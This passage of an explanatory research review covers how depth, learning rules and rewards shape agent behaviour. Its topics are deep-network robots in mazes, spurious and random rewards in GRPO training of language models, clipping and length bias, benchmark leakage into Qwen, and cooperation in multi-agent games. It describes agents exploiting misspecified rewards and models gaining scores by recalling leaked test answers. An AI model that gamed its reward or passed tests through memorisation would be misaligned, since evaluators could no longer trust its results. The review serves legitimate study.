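Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily, such as 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. On open ground, Wang and colleagues saw the 4-layer humanoid fall over or throw itself towards the goal, while the 16-layer one walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal, a 64-layer humanoid struggled at the wall and collapsed. Humanoids with 256 layers got over it, either by folding forward and launching themselves across or by sitting on it and wriggling towards the goal.

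An agent's score can jump even when its learning is gradual. A humanoid that stays on its feet a little longer with each added network layer scores almost nothing until it can reach the goal. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of performance in two video games. Average returns rose unevenly as they increased the computation spent on training. Ratings based on pairwise comparisons, in which the agent with the higher return in the same test world won, rose much more smoothly and were easier to predict.

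In the U4 maze, an ant has to start by walking away from its goal. Wang and colleagues mapped the values that the networks gave to different places. The 4-layer network's values followed the straight-line distance to the goal, through the wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the path around it. The shallow network has in effect learned that closer is better, a simpler rule that works in open ground but not in this maze.

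Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks do better because they learn more from the same experience or because they explore better and so collect better experience. They had one agent collect experience while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from it. When the collector used a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested, but when it used a shallow network, both learners did about equally badly. So a deep network can learn more than a shallow one, but only from the better experience that a deep network collects.

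### Thresholds that depend on the method

Adding layers didn't help most of the other methods Wang and colleagues tried. Three versions of temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects each guess using its next guess, as in the row of cells, gained nothing beyond 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Two methods that imitate the agent's own earlier runs failed on the humanoid and on the ant's big maze at any depth, though one of them improved with depth on the easy pushing task. Even the contrastive method gained little from depth when it learned from a fixed set of recordings, and in two of three such tests it did drastically worse with 64 layers than with 4.

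SAC, one of the temporal-difference methods, used a network of ordinary size and did about as well in the humanoid mazes as the very deep contrastive networks. A high score in those mazes therefore doesn't require great depth, although nobody has shown that SAC's humanoids move the same way as those trained with the deep networks.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the contrastive method benefits because it learns by classification, sorting goals the agent reached from goals it didn't, instead of estimating a number. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a second classification method, which trains networks to predict when an agent will reach its goal. With 32 layers, this method did substantially better than 64-layer contrastive networks in 7 of 12 environments.

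Other changes lower the depth an agent needs. *ANCRe* (2026) rearranged the connections between layers, and its 16-layer networks matched or beat standard 64-layer ones on four of the robot tasks. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the networks learned from sequences of three actions instead of single actions. A 2-layer network then did about as well in the ant's hardest maze as a 16-layer network trained in the usual way. Critical depth therefore depends on the task, the network design and the learning method together. Humanoids that start walking at 16 layers under one method may need a different depth under another.

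How a robot moves also depends on what its training rewards. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues first rewarded their humanoid only for reaching the goal quickly. As its network grew from 4 to 32 layers, its success rate rose from below 40 percent to 100 percent. But it lunged at the goal at full speed and fell on arrival, so it spent almost no time there. When they changed the objective to require 32 consecutive steps at the goal, the 32-layer humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance and stayed for nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps.

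So a humanoid may throw itself at its goal for either of two reasons. Wang and colleagues' 4-layer humanoid lunged because its network couldn't learn anything better, even though its objective already favoured staying at the goal. This is effect (c). The 32-layer humanoid lunged because its objective favoured only speed, which is effect (a). The two would look much alike on video, but adding layers would fix the behaviour only in the 4-layer humanoid.

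### A larger network that falls behind for a while

Zheng and colleagues found a change of strategy in Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. On its first level, an agent can earn rewards by fighting enemies or by finding its way into a dungeon. Fighting is easier to learn, but entering the dungeon earns a larger reward, and on this level the agent can get in without fighting.

Zheng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger network with equal training computation, measured as computation per frame times the number of frames. A network that needs half as much computation per frame therefore gets twice as much experience. The larger network did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵.

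The dip coincided with the change of strategy. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting and rarely entered the dungeon. By 3 × 10¹⁴, they were entering it and avoiding fights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives up one skill for another can reuse the same capacity, so extra experience helps more than a larger network would. They did not test this explanation separately. The larger Craftax network recovered with more training, unlike the large Oware networks, which ended up weaker than smaller ones.

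### Identical settings, different results

A learning agent starts with random weights, explores partly at random, and may face random events in its environment. A program generates the random numbers for all of these from a single starting number, called the seed. Changing the seed gives another run with the same settings but different random numbers.

These runs can differ a great deal. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the groups was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), as if they had come from two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will look more uneven than others, so this result shows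 what can happen with five runs, not what usually happens. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five runs or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also found that the effect of network size depended on the learning algorithm. On a one-legged hopping robot, PPO had an average return of 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-neuron layers, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. TRPO did slightly better with the larger network. With PPO, each update changed the larger network's policy far more than the smaller one's, and the researchers suggest that other settings may need adjusting to compensate. Without such adjustments, an experiment on network size may instead measure how poorly the learning settings suit the larger network.

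An agent's return also may not show what strategy it learned. In a swimming task, an agent could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, and someone who saw only its learning curve might conclude that it was learning to swim. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended showing what trained agents do as well as what they score.

Reporting has improved since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues of comparisons on a set of Atari games. More than half the time, comparing plain averages over five runs per game pointed to a difference that didn't exist. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging, and an uncertainty range calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs. Zheng and colleagues used the interquartile mean, with ten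 seeds per setting in their main experiments and five in the analysis of fighting and dungeons.

### When a difference in strategy is systematic

A setting systematically affects strategy if it predicts an agent's behavior better than chance differences between runs would. The most direct way to check is to define the strategies in advance, train several agents at each setting and count how many adopt each strategy.

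Suppose a researcher trains five small and five large traffic agents, and all the small ones merge while all the large ones block the ramp. If size made no difference, the five blocking agents would be equally likely to be any five of the ten. There are 252 ways to choose them, and only two put all five in the same size group, so this split would occur by chance 0.8 percent of the time. If four large agents and one small one block the ramp, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 21 percent of the time. With three agents of each size, even a perfect split would occur by chance 10 percent of the time, so three seeds per size are too few to establish a difference by counting strategies alone.

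Wang and colleagues used five seeds for their main comparison of depths and three for the other experiments in the body of their paper. Their scores leave little doubt that depth matters. On open ground, the humanoid's average rose from 12.6 to 649 steps with deeper networks. The standard errors were 1.3 and 19, so the gap is more than 30 times the uncertainty. The team also repeated the humanoid experiment with another version of the physics software, and deeper networks again did better.

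But their descriptions of movement rest on selected examples, and they don't report how many humanoids at each depth walked, fell or climbed. The scores provide some evidence about walking on open ground. In Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' tests, humanoids that fell when they reached the goal spent almost no time there, so an agent that stays near it for 649 steps has very probably learned to balance.

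The scores are much less informative about the U-shaped maze. In Wang and colleagues' example, a 64-layer humanoid collapses at the wall, but 64-layer networks averaged 159 steps near the goal in this maze, so at least some of their attempts must have succeeded. At 256 layers, one humanoid launched itself over the wall and another wriggled across. Depth may well have made it possible to cross the wall, with the random seed determining which method the humanoid learned.

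Pan and colleagues' traffic study also provides stronger evidence about scores than about strategies. Blocking the ramp explains why average speed and commute times both rose with the larger agents, and the paper includes an example of a car doing this. But we can't tell from a reward total whether every large agent stopped its car or some kept the highway fast in other ways. The Craftax study comes closest to a proper count of strategies, because the game records each time an agent defeats an enemy or enters the dungeon, and Zheng and colleagues reported those success rates for both network sizes.

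## Language models trained with the same reward

Unlike the simulated robots, which started with random weights, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before it starts learning from rewards. Two language models trained on the same task with the same reward can therefore end up very different, and some models improve almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones.

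A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. For these models, "innate" refers to what the model learned from that training, before reward training began, as well as its architecture and the rule that updates its weights.

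### Rewards for answers a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely and the others less likely.

A popular version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which appeared in 2024. It gives solution i in a group an advantage of

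Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the solution's reward, and it applies that advantage to every token in the solution. Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no solution is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

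So this training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a puzzle can be solved only by abandoning a failed attempt and starting again. One model does this in 10 percent of its solutions and another in 0.01 percent. If each samples four solutions, the chance that at least one includes a fresh start is 34 percent for the first model and 0.04 percent for the second. The optimum under this reward is the same for both models: answering every problem correctly. If they end up with different scores, that is effect (c) from the first section, in which a setting changes how close a limited learner gets to the optimum.

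### Two models play Countdown

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two base models of about 3 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. Players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models trained for 250 steps using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with four sampled solutions per puzzle.

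Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began writing much longer solutions and getting more of them right. It finished at about 60 percent, while Llama reached 30 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four habits in the solutions:

- checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
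- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four habits far more often than Llama before any reward training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, had more of the habits than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama on worked Countdown solutions before the reward training. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote these solutions to display chosen habits. After both stages of training, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every worked solution was wrong, as long as the solutions displayed the habits. When the solutions contained only meaningless filler of the same length, its score stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so training on longer answers was not enough by itself.

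During reward training, a Llama model that had already been trained on examples of all four habits used checking and backtracking more, and subgoals and working backwards less. All five sets of habit examples included backtracking, so the experiment didn't test whether the other three habits would have been enough without it.

Worked Countdown solutions might also teach something specific to Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues therefore sorted ordinary mathematical web pages into those that showed the habits and those that mostly didn't. A large Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format, at 8.3 million tokens each. They then trained Llama models on one set or the other before the reward training. After the reward training, the model trained on the habit-rich pages did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. Since Qwen had rewritten both sets, copying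 Qwen's style doesn't explain the gap.

This is good evidence that a model's starting habits can determine how much it gains from a reward. But it comes from two small models and one game, and a different task might depend on different habits.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made the reward progressively worse while keeping the rest of the training the same. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each reward.

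| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of solutions) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were mistakes the model itself often made. A perfect learner given that reward would learn to make those mistakes, which is effect (a), yet the model became more accurate. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. The reward may also have taught the model to write its answers in a form the checking program could read.

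Models from other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, mostly gained little from the same random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. OLMo models improved clearly only when correct answers earned the reward. A designer who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit the reward with an improvement that depended on the model.

The Qwen mathematics models were unusual in often writing Python code in their solutions. They couldn't run the code, so they made up its output, often accurately. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose from 65 percent to 95.6 percent. With correct rewards, it also rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

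Shao and colleagues also made models begin every solution with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python", without any training. The last two columns give overall accuracy before and after this change. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Solutions with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in words | Overall | Overall, Python forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
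| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

(For the first model's accuracy in words, the paper gives both 28.0 and 35.0, but only 28.0 is consistent with its overall score.)

The mathematics model's answers tend to be better when it uses code, while the next two models' answers tend to be worse. This fits the training results for Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, which improved mainly by switching away from code. Only the random reward gave it no clear gain.

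But the habit of using code can't explain all of these results. If the mathematics model's solutions with code stayed 60.9 percent accurate, raising their share to 95.6 percent would bring its overall score to about 59.5 percent. That increase would account for less than half of the gain from random rewards. Forcing Qwen2.5-7B to use Python also lowered its score to 22.2 percent, well below the 39.9 percent it normally achieved with code, so the sentence used to force Python must have done more than increase the use of code.

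In another test, solutions that contained Python received no reward. The reward for a boxed answer then stopped helping the mathematics model. The reward for correct answers still helped, and so did the reward for wrong answers, though less on harder tests. Shao and colleagues give writing code as one example of a habit that training can amplify, and less repetition as another.

### How the update rule can favour old habits

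A random reward has the same average for every policy, so every policy is optimal. Any systematic change must therefore come from the rest of the training. Training with a random reward is an extreme case of effect (b), where a setting determines which of several equally good policies the agent learns.

GRPO compares each solution with its group, rewarding some and penalising others. When the rewards are random, the penalised solutions are as likely to be correct as the rewarded ones, so on average the two effects cancel. Even if most of the rewarded solutions are correct, that doesn't explain why random rewards help.

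Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, a part of the update rule that keeps the policy from changing too much at once. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the solution. Training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

where clip(ρ) is ρ itself between 0.8 and 1.2, and the nearer of those limits otherwise. With a positive advantage A, training stops raising a token's probability once ρ passes 1.2. With a negative A, it stops lowering the probability once ρ falls below 0.8.

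Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages balance when ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative advantages have an effect, and they push the probability back down. Below 0.8, only positive advantages have an effect, and they push it back up.

A token that started with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. Its lower limit is 0.68, below which clipping pushes it up. A token that started at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross either one. Clipping therefore favours tokens that already had a high probability. If the model's usual way of answering works well, this could raise accuracy.

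When Shao and colleagues trained with clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens and the use of code both rose. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant and random rewards brought no reliable gain in 650 steps. This supports their explanation, but two of their three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. When they simply switched clipping off, results varied greatly with the random seed, as they did for the simulated robots, and some runs improved a lot by chance.

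Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree with this account that clipping concentrates the model on what it already tends to write, but dispute that this explains the higher scores. They derived limits on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but greater predictability does not by itself make answers more accurate.

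### Had Qwen seen the test?

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the same Qwen mathematics model with different prompts. It scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with Qwen's standard template around each question and 69.0 percent with the question alone. Training with random rewards for 300 steps had raised the model's score from 49.4 to 70.8 percent, little more than the gain from removing the template. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5 percent.

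Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the same objection to several papers on reward training, including *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed how sensitive the model was to its prompt. In their post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the model's score by 19.4 percent over the default prompt.

A more serious objection is that Qwen had seen the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

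| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only that first part of each one. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it answered 2 percent correctly. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training text included MATH-500.

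Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. The answers often had many decimals, and a reward of 1 for an exact match would have been almost impossible to earn. For the correct-answer condition, they therefore used a graded reward,

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (They also added a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 100, answering 100.5 earns 0.7475 and answering 102 earns 0.49.

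With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers brought at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined Qwen's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. Like Shao and colleagues, they attribute the effect to clipping, but Shao and colleagues think it amplifies useful habits. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the correct answers on MATH-500 already have high probabilities, so clipping favours them. On the 10-step problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping can limit both increases, at 0.6, and decreases, at 0.4.

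The fresh problems also differ from MATH-500 in being pure arithmetic, and code may help less with them than with competition problems. Random rewards didn't improve performance on them, as expected if leakage caused the earlier gains, but this doesn't rule out that habits also contributed.

Some of Shao and colleagues' own results support the objection. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Other results are harder to explain by memory. The Qwen mathematics model stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it could not have solved by recalling memorised answers. However, it stopped using code when the problems were retold as a different story.

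Chen and colleagues responded to the leakage argument by training more models. They found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ, another Alibaba model family, and concluded that leakage cannot be the only cause. They also describe experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes reduced it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for leakage and identifies layers inside Qwen that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked whenever a model gets it right only after training, so it assumes part of what is in dispute.

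In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues wrote that random rewards can produce large gains without any genuine improvement in ability. The leak is well documented, and prompt effects are about as large as the disputed gain, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from useful habits. Either way, the improvement came from what was already in Qwen before this training, since a random reward carries no information about mathematics.

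### Why wrong answers grew longer

A small change to the update rule can also have a systematic effect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that it had trained with GRPO directly from a base model. Its solutions grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues traced some of the growth to a division in GRPO's formula. Leaving out an optional penalty for straying from the original model, GRPO tries to increase

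(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

where G is the number of solutions in the group, Lᵢ is the length of solution i in tokens, and the second sum runs over those tokens. Dividing by Lᵢ spreads each solution's advantage over its length, so every token gets a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ. In the earlier group with 2 correct solutions out of 8, the weights are as follows.

| | 100 tokens long | 1,000 tokens long |
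|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong solution | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

Training reinforces a short correct solution more strongly than a long one, which favours brevity. Among wrong solutions, the long one gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training discourages it less, and the model's wrong answers get longer over many updates.

The reward does not depend on length, because every correct solution earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Dividing by length favors shorter correct solutions and longer wrong ones. If a model always answered correctly, every advantage would be 0 and the division would have no effect. The bias towards long wrong answers therefore exists only in a model that still makes mistakes, and it should be most visible on problems the model often fails.

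Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. Every token in a wrong solution then gets the same penalty however long the solution is. In their tests, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias independently. Consistent with the formula, it also reports that a related method produced longer outputs when training used both correct and wrong solutions than when it used only correct ones.

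Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. The division doubles every advantage when 4 of 8 solutions are correct (standard deviation 0.5) and triples it when only 1 of 8 is correct (0.33). *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's answers grow longer without becoming more accurate.

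The length bias doesn't rule out real reflection in these models. DeepSeek's base model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reward training, and R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model. But Liu and colleagues found that solutions with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. That is compatible with the Countdown results, because a model may reflect most on the problems it finds hardest, but it does mean that longer answers are poor evidence of better reasoning. The length bias also affects some popular versions of PPO, which divide by length as GRPO does.

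### Whether longer training removes the dependence

Two models that fall short of the same optimum might eventually converge with more training. Researchers disagree about how far reward training can take a model beyond its starting abilities, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews both positions. Some argue that training only makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. They point out that the base model often solves at least as many problems as the trained one when both get many attempts per problem. Others argue that enough training on new kinds of tasks lets a model find solutions it could not produce before. The review concludes that the outcome depends on how close the task is to the limits of the base model's ability.

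*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested whether longer training helps after progress seems to have stopped. Another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, although the paper describes the gain in reasoning as modest. In earlier, shorter training, most of the improvement had come from putting answers in the required format.

The same study looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. On average, 23.5 percent of its individual attempts were correct. For these problems, training raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

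*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response could raise its reasoning performance to that of its reward-trained counterpart. Comparing a reward-trained model with a badly prompted base model can therefore exaggerate how much the model learned from the reward.

The line between choosing existing solutions and creating new ones is less sharp than the debate suggests, because it can depend on how many solutions are sampled. If a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right half the time, it completes the whole calculation once in 1,024 attempts on average, and 16 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Someone who sampled 16 solutions before training would conclude that the model had gained a new ability, while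 someone who sampled 10,000 would have already found the solution. Wu and colleagues similarly explain Qwen's progress on fresh arithmetic problems as single-step skills carrying over to longer problems.

More training may not help a model that lacks a necessary habit. The hypothetical model that backtracks in 0.01 percent of its solutions would need about 2,500 puzzles, at four solutions each, to produce one example. Meanwhile, training would strengthen whatever else had earned rewards, which could make backtracking even rarer. Gandhi and colleagues stopped training their Llama model after 250 steps, so their experiment does not show whether it would have caught up. Changing the text the model was trained on beforehand did close the gap. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a Llama model of the same size could reach a higher level through reward training if it had first been trained on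 extra mathematical text.

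## Agents that share apples or hunt together

When several agents learn in the same world, each may gain by helping the others or by exploiting them. An agent's network and reward then affect both how well it performs and how it treats the others.

Researchers study such cases as social dilemmas, in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows a player's own payoff in the version that *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses.

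| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the partner does, but both players get 1 if they both defect and 3 if they both cooperate. The four payoffs are R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting against a cooperator (4) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear that the partner will defect (P > S) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt, where R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, has only fear, so a player who is sure the partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too.

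When two agents share apples or hunt together, both can gain, so the best policy for each depends on what its partner does. In Go, by contrast, one player's gain is the other's loss, and minimax play is the natural standard.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a payoff matrix, cooperating is a single move that anyone can make. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built two grid-world games in which agents have to learn the long sequences of steps needed to cooperate or defect.

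In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a fixed time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting a rival twice brings no reward in itself, but it removes the rival from play for a while, leaving all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. If one wolf touches the prey while the other is nearby, both get a larger reward than a wolf gets for a lone capture. The idea is that two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers better than one. Here the measure of defection was how often wolves hunted alone.

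Each agent was a Q-learner that used a neural network to estimate the return from each of its eight actions. By default, the network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The agents learned independently. Each treated the other as part of its environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. They trained for 40 million steps in Gathering.

In the apple game, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tagged rival stayed out for longer. In the hunting game, wolves hunted together more when joint captures earned a larger reward and when the partner didn't have to be so close. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt, while in others the first wolf to find the prey waited for its partner.

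To connect these games with the classic ones, Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff matrices from play. They treated policies from peaceful settings as cooperators and policies from aggressive settings as defectors, matched them against each other, and averaged the returns. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts, and games of Chicken, in which the only reason to defect is greed.

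### Changing the agents instead of the game

Leibo and colleagues then varied three settings of the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |

A larger network thus made agents less cooperative in the apple game and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the larger network learned more of whichever behaviour was harder to learn. In the apple game, tagging a rival requires aiming at a moving target, while collecting apples peacefully requires little attention to the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes coordination, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

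As an invented example, suppose a wolf receives a reward of 1 for a lone capture, and each wolf receives 3 for a joint capture. If wolves with small networks complete a quarter of their joint hunts and otherwise catch nothing, each averages 0.75 per joint hunt, so hunting alone is better. If wolves with larger networks complete half, each averages 1.5. Similarly, suppose an agent in Gathering would collect 10 apples if it ignored its rival. Aiming takes time in which it could have collected 2 apples, and a successful tag lets it collect 6 extra. With a 20 percent success rate, aggression yields an average of 10 − 2 + 1.2 = 9.2 apples, fewer than if it ignored its rival. With a 60 percent success rate, the average rises to 11.6.

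A payoff matrix leaves out these success rates because it lists only what finished strategies earn against each other, as if they were equally easy to carry out. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone with only the matrices would expect network size to have the same effect in both. One could estimate a separate matrix for each network size, but only after training the agents, when the difference would already be visible.

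The effect of network size here is a case of (c) from the first section, while the discount factor may also change which policy is best. Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient agents fire more in Gathering because tagging rewards the shooter only later, when it has the apples to itself. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents had no reason to fire. Leibo and colleagues give no similar explanation for Wolfpack, where one might expect patience to help, since a wolf that waits for its partner gives up a quick reward for a larger one.

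More stored experience gives an agent more practice with the other agent's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues argue that in Gathering, this helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives them more chances to learn to coordinate.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately. The comparison covered only two network sizes, both for a simple type of learner from 2017. The aggression measure counts shots, not hits, so it doesn't show directly that larger networks aimed better. A more direct test would be to make aiming easier, for example with a wider beam, and see whether the difference in aggression between the two network sizes shrank.

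Network size can also affect how much results vary. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), cooperation rates were much less certain with 64-neuron networks than with 128-neuron ones. With few runs, this variation could be mistaken for a difference in strategy, as it can with the simulated robots.

### When patience helps cooperation

Patience had the opposite effect in a more recent study. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when learning agents can sustain cooperation. In its basic game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b, so defecting is always better in a single round. But agents that meet repeatedly and remember the last round can learn a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which is to cooperate if both made the same choice last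 time and defect otherwise.

Suppose c is 1, b is 3 and both agents follow this rule. Over two rounds of cooperation, each earns 2 + 2γ. An agent that defects once gets 3 immediately, but in the next round both defect and earn nothing, after which they cooperate again. Cooperating is therefore better if 2 + 2γ > 3, which means that γ must be above 0.5. In general, the condition is

γ > c / (b − c)

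The delayed benefit comes from cooperating in this game and from aggression in Gathering. Patience could lead agents to favour that benefit in both games, though this doesn't explain the Wolfpack result.

Geng and colleagues also show that starting values can lead agents to cooperate even though defecting would earn each of them more. In the single-round version, Q-learners that begin with high enough estimates can settle into mostly cooperating, as long as they pick random actions with a probability below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 when b is 4 and c is 1. They then explore too little to correct their estimates. This is another case of effect (c), and more exploration removes it.

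They also found that agents escape mutual defection sooner when each update averages fewer experiences, because chance then has more influence on learning. This doesn't contradict Leibo and colleagues' result about larger stores, because store size determines how far back an agent's experience goes, not how many experiences each update averages.

### Envy and guilt as internal rewards

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack cared only about their own rewards. Many people also dislike unequal outcomes, and the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into an internal reward for learning agents. In a group of N agents where agent i earns rᵢ, its internal reward is

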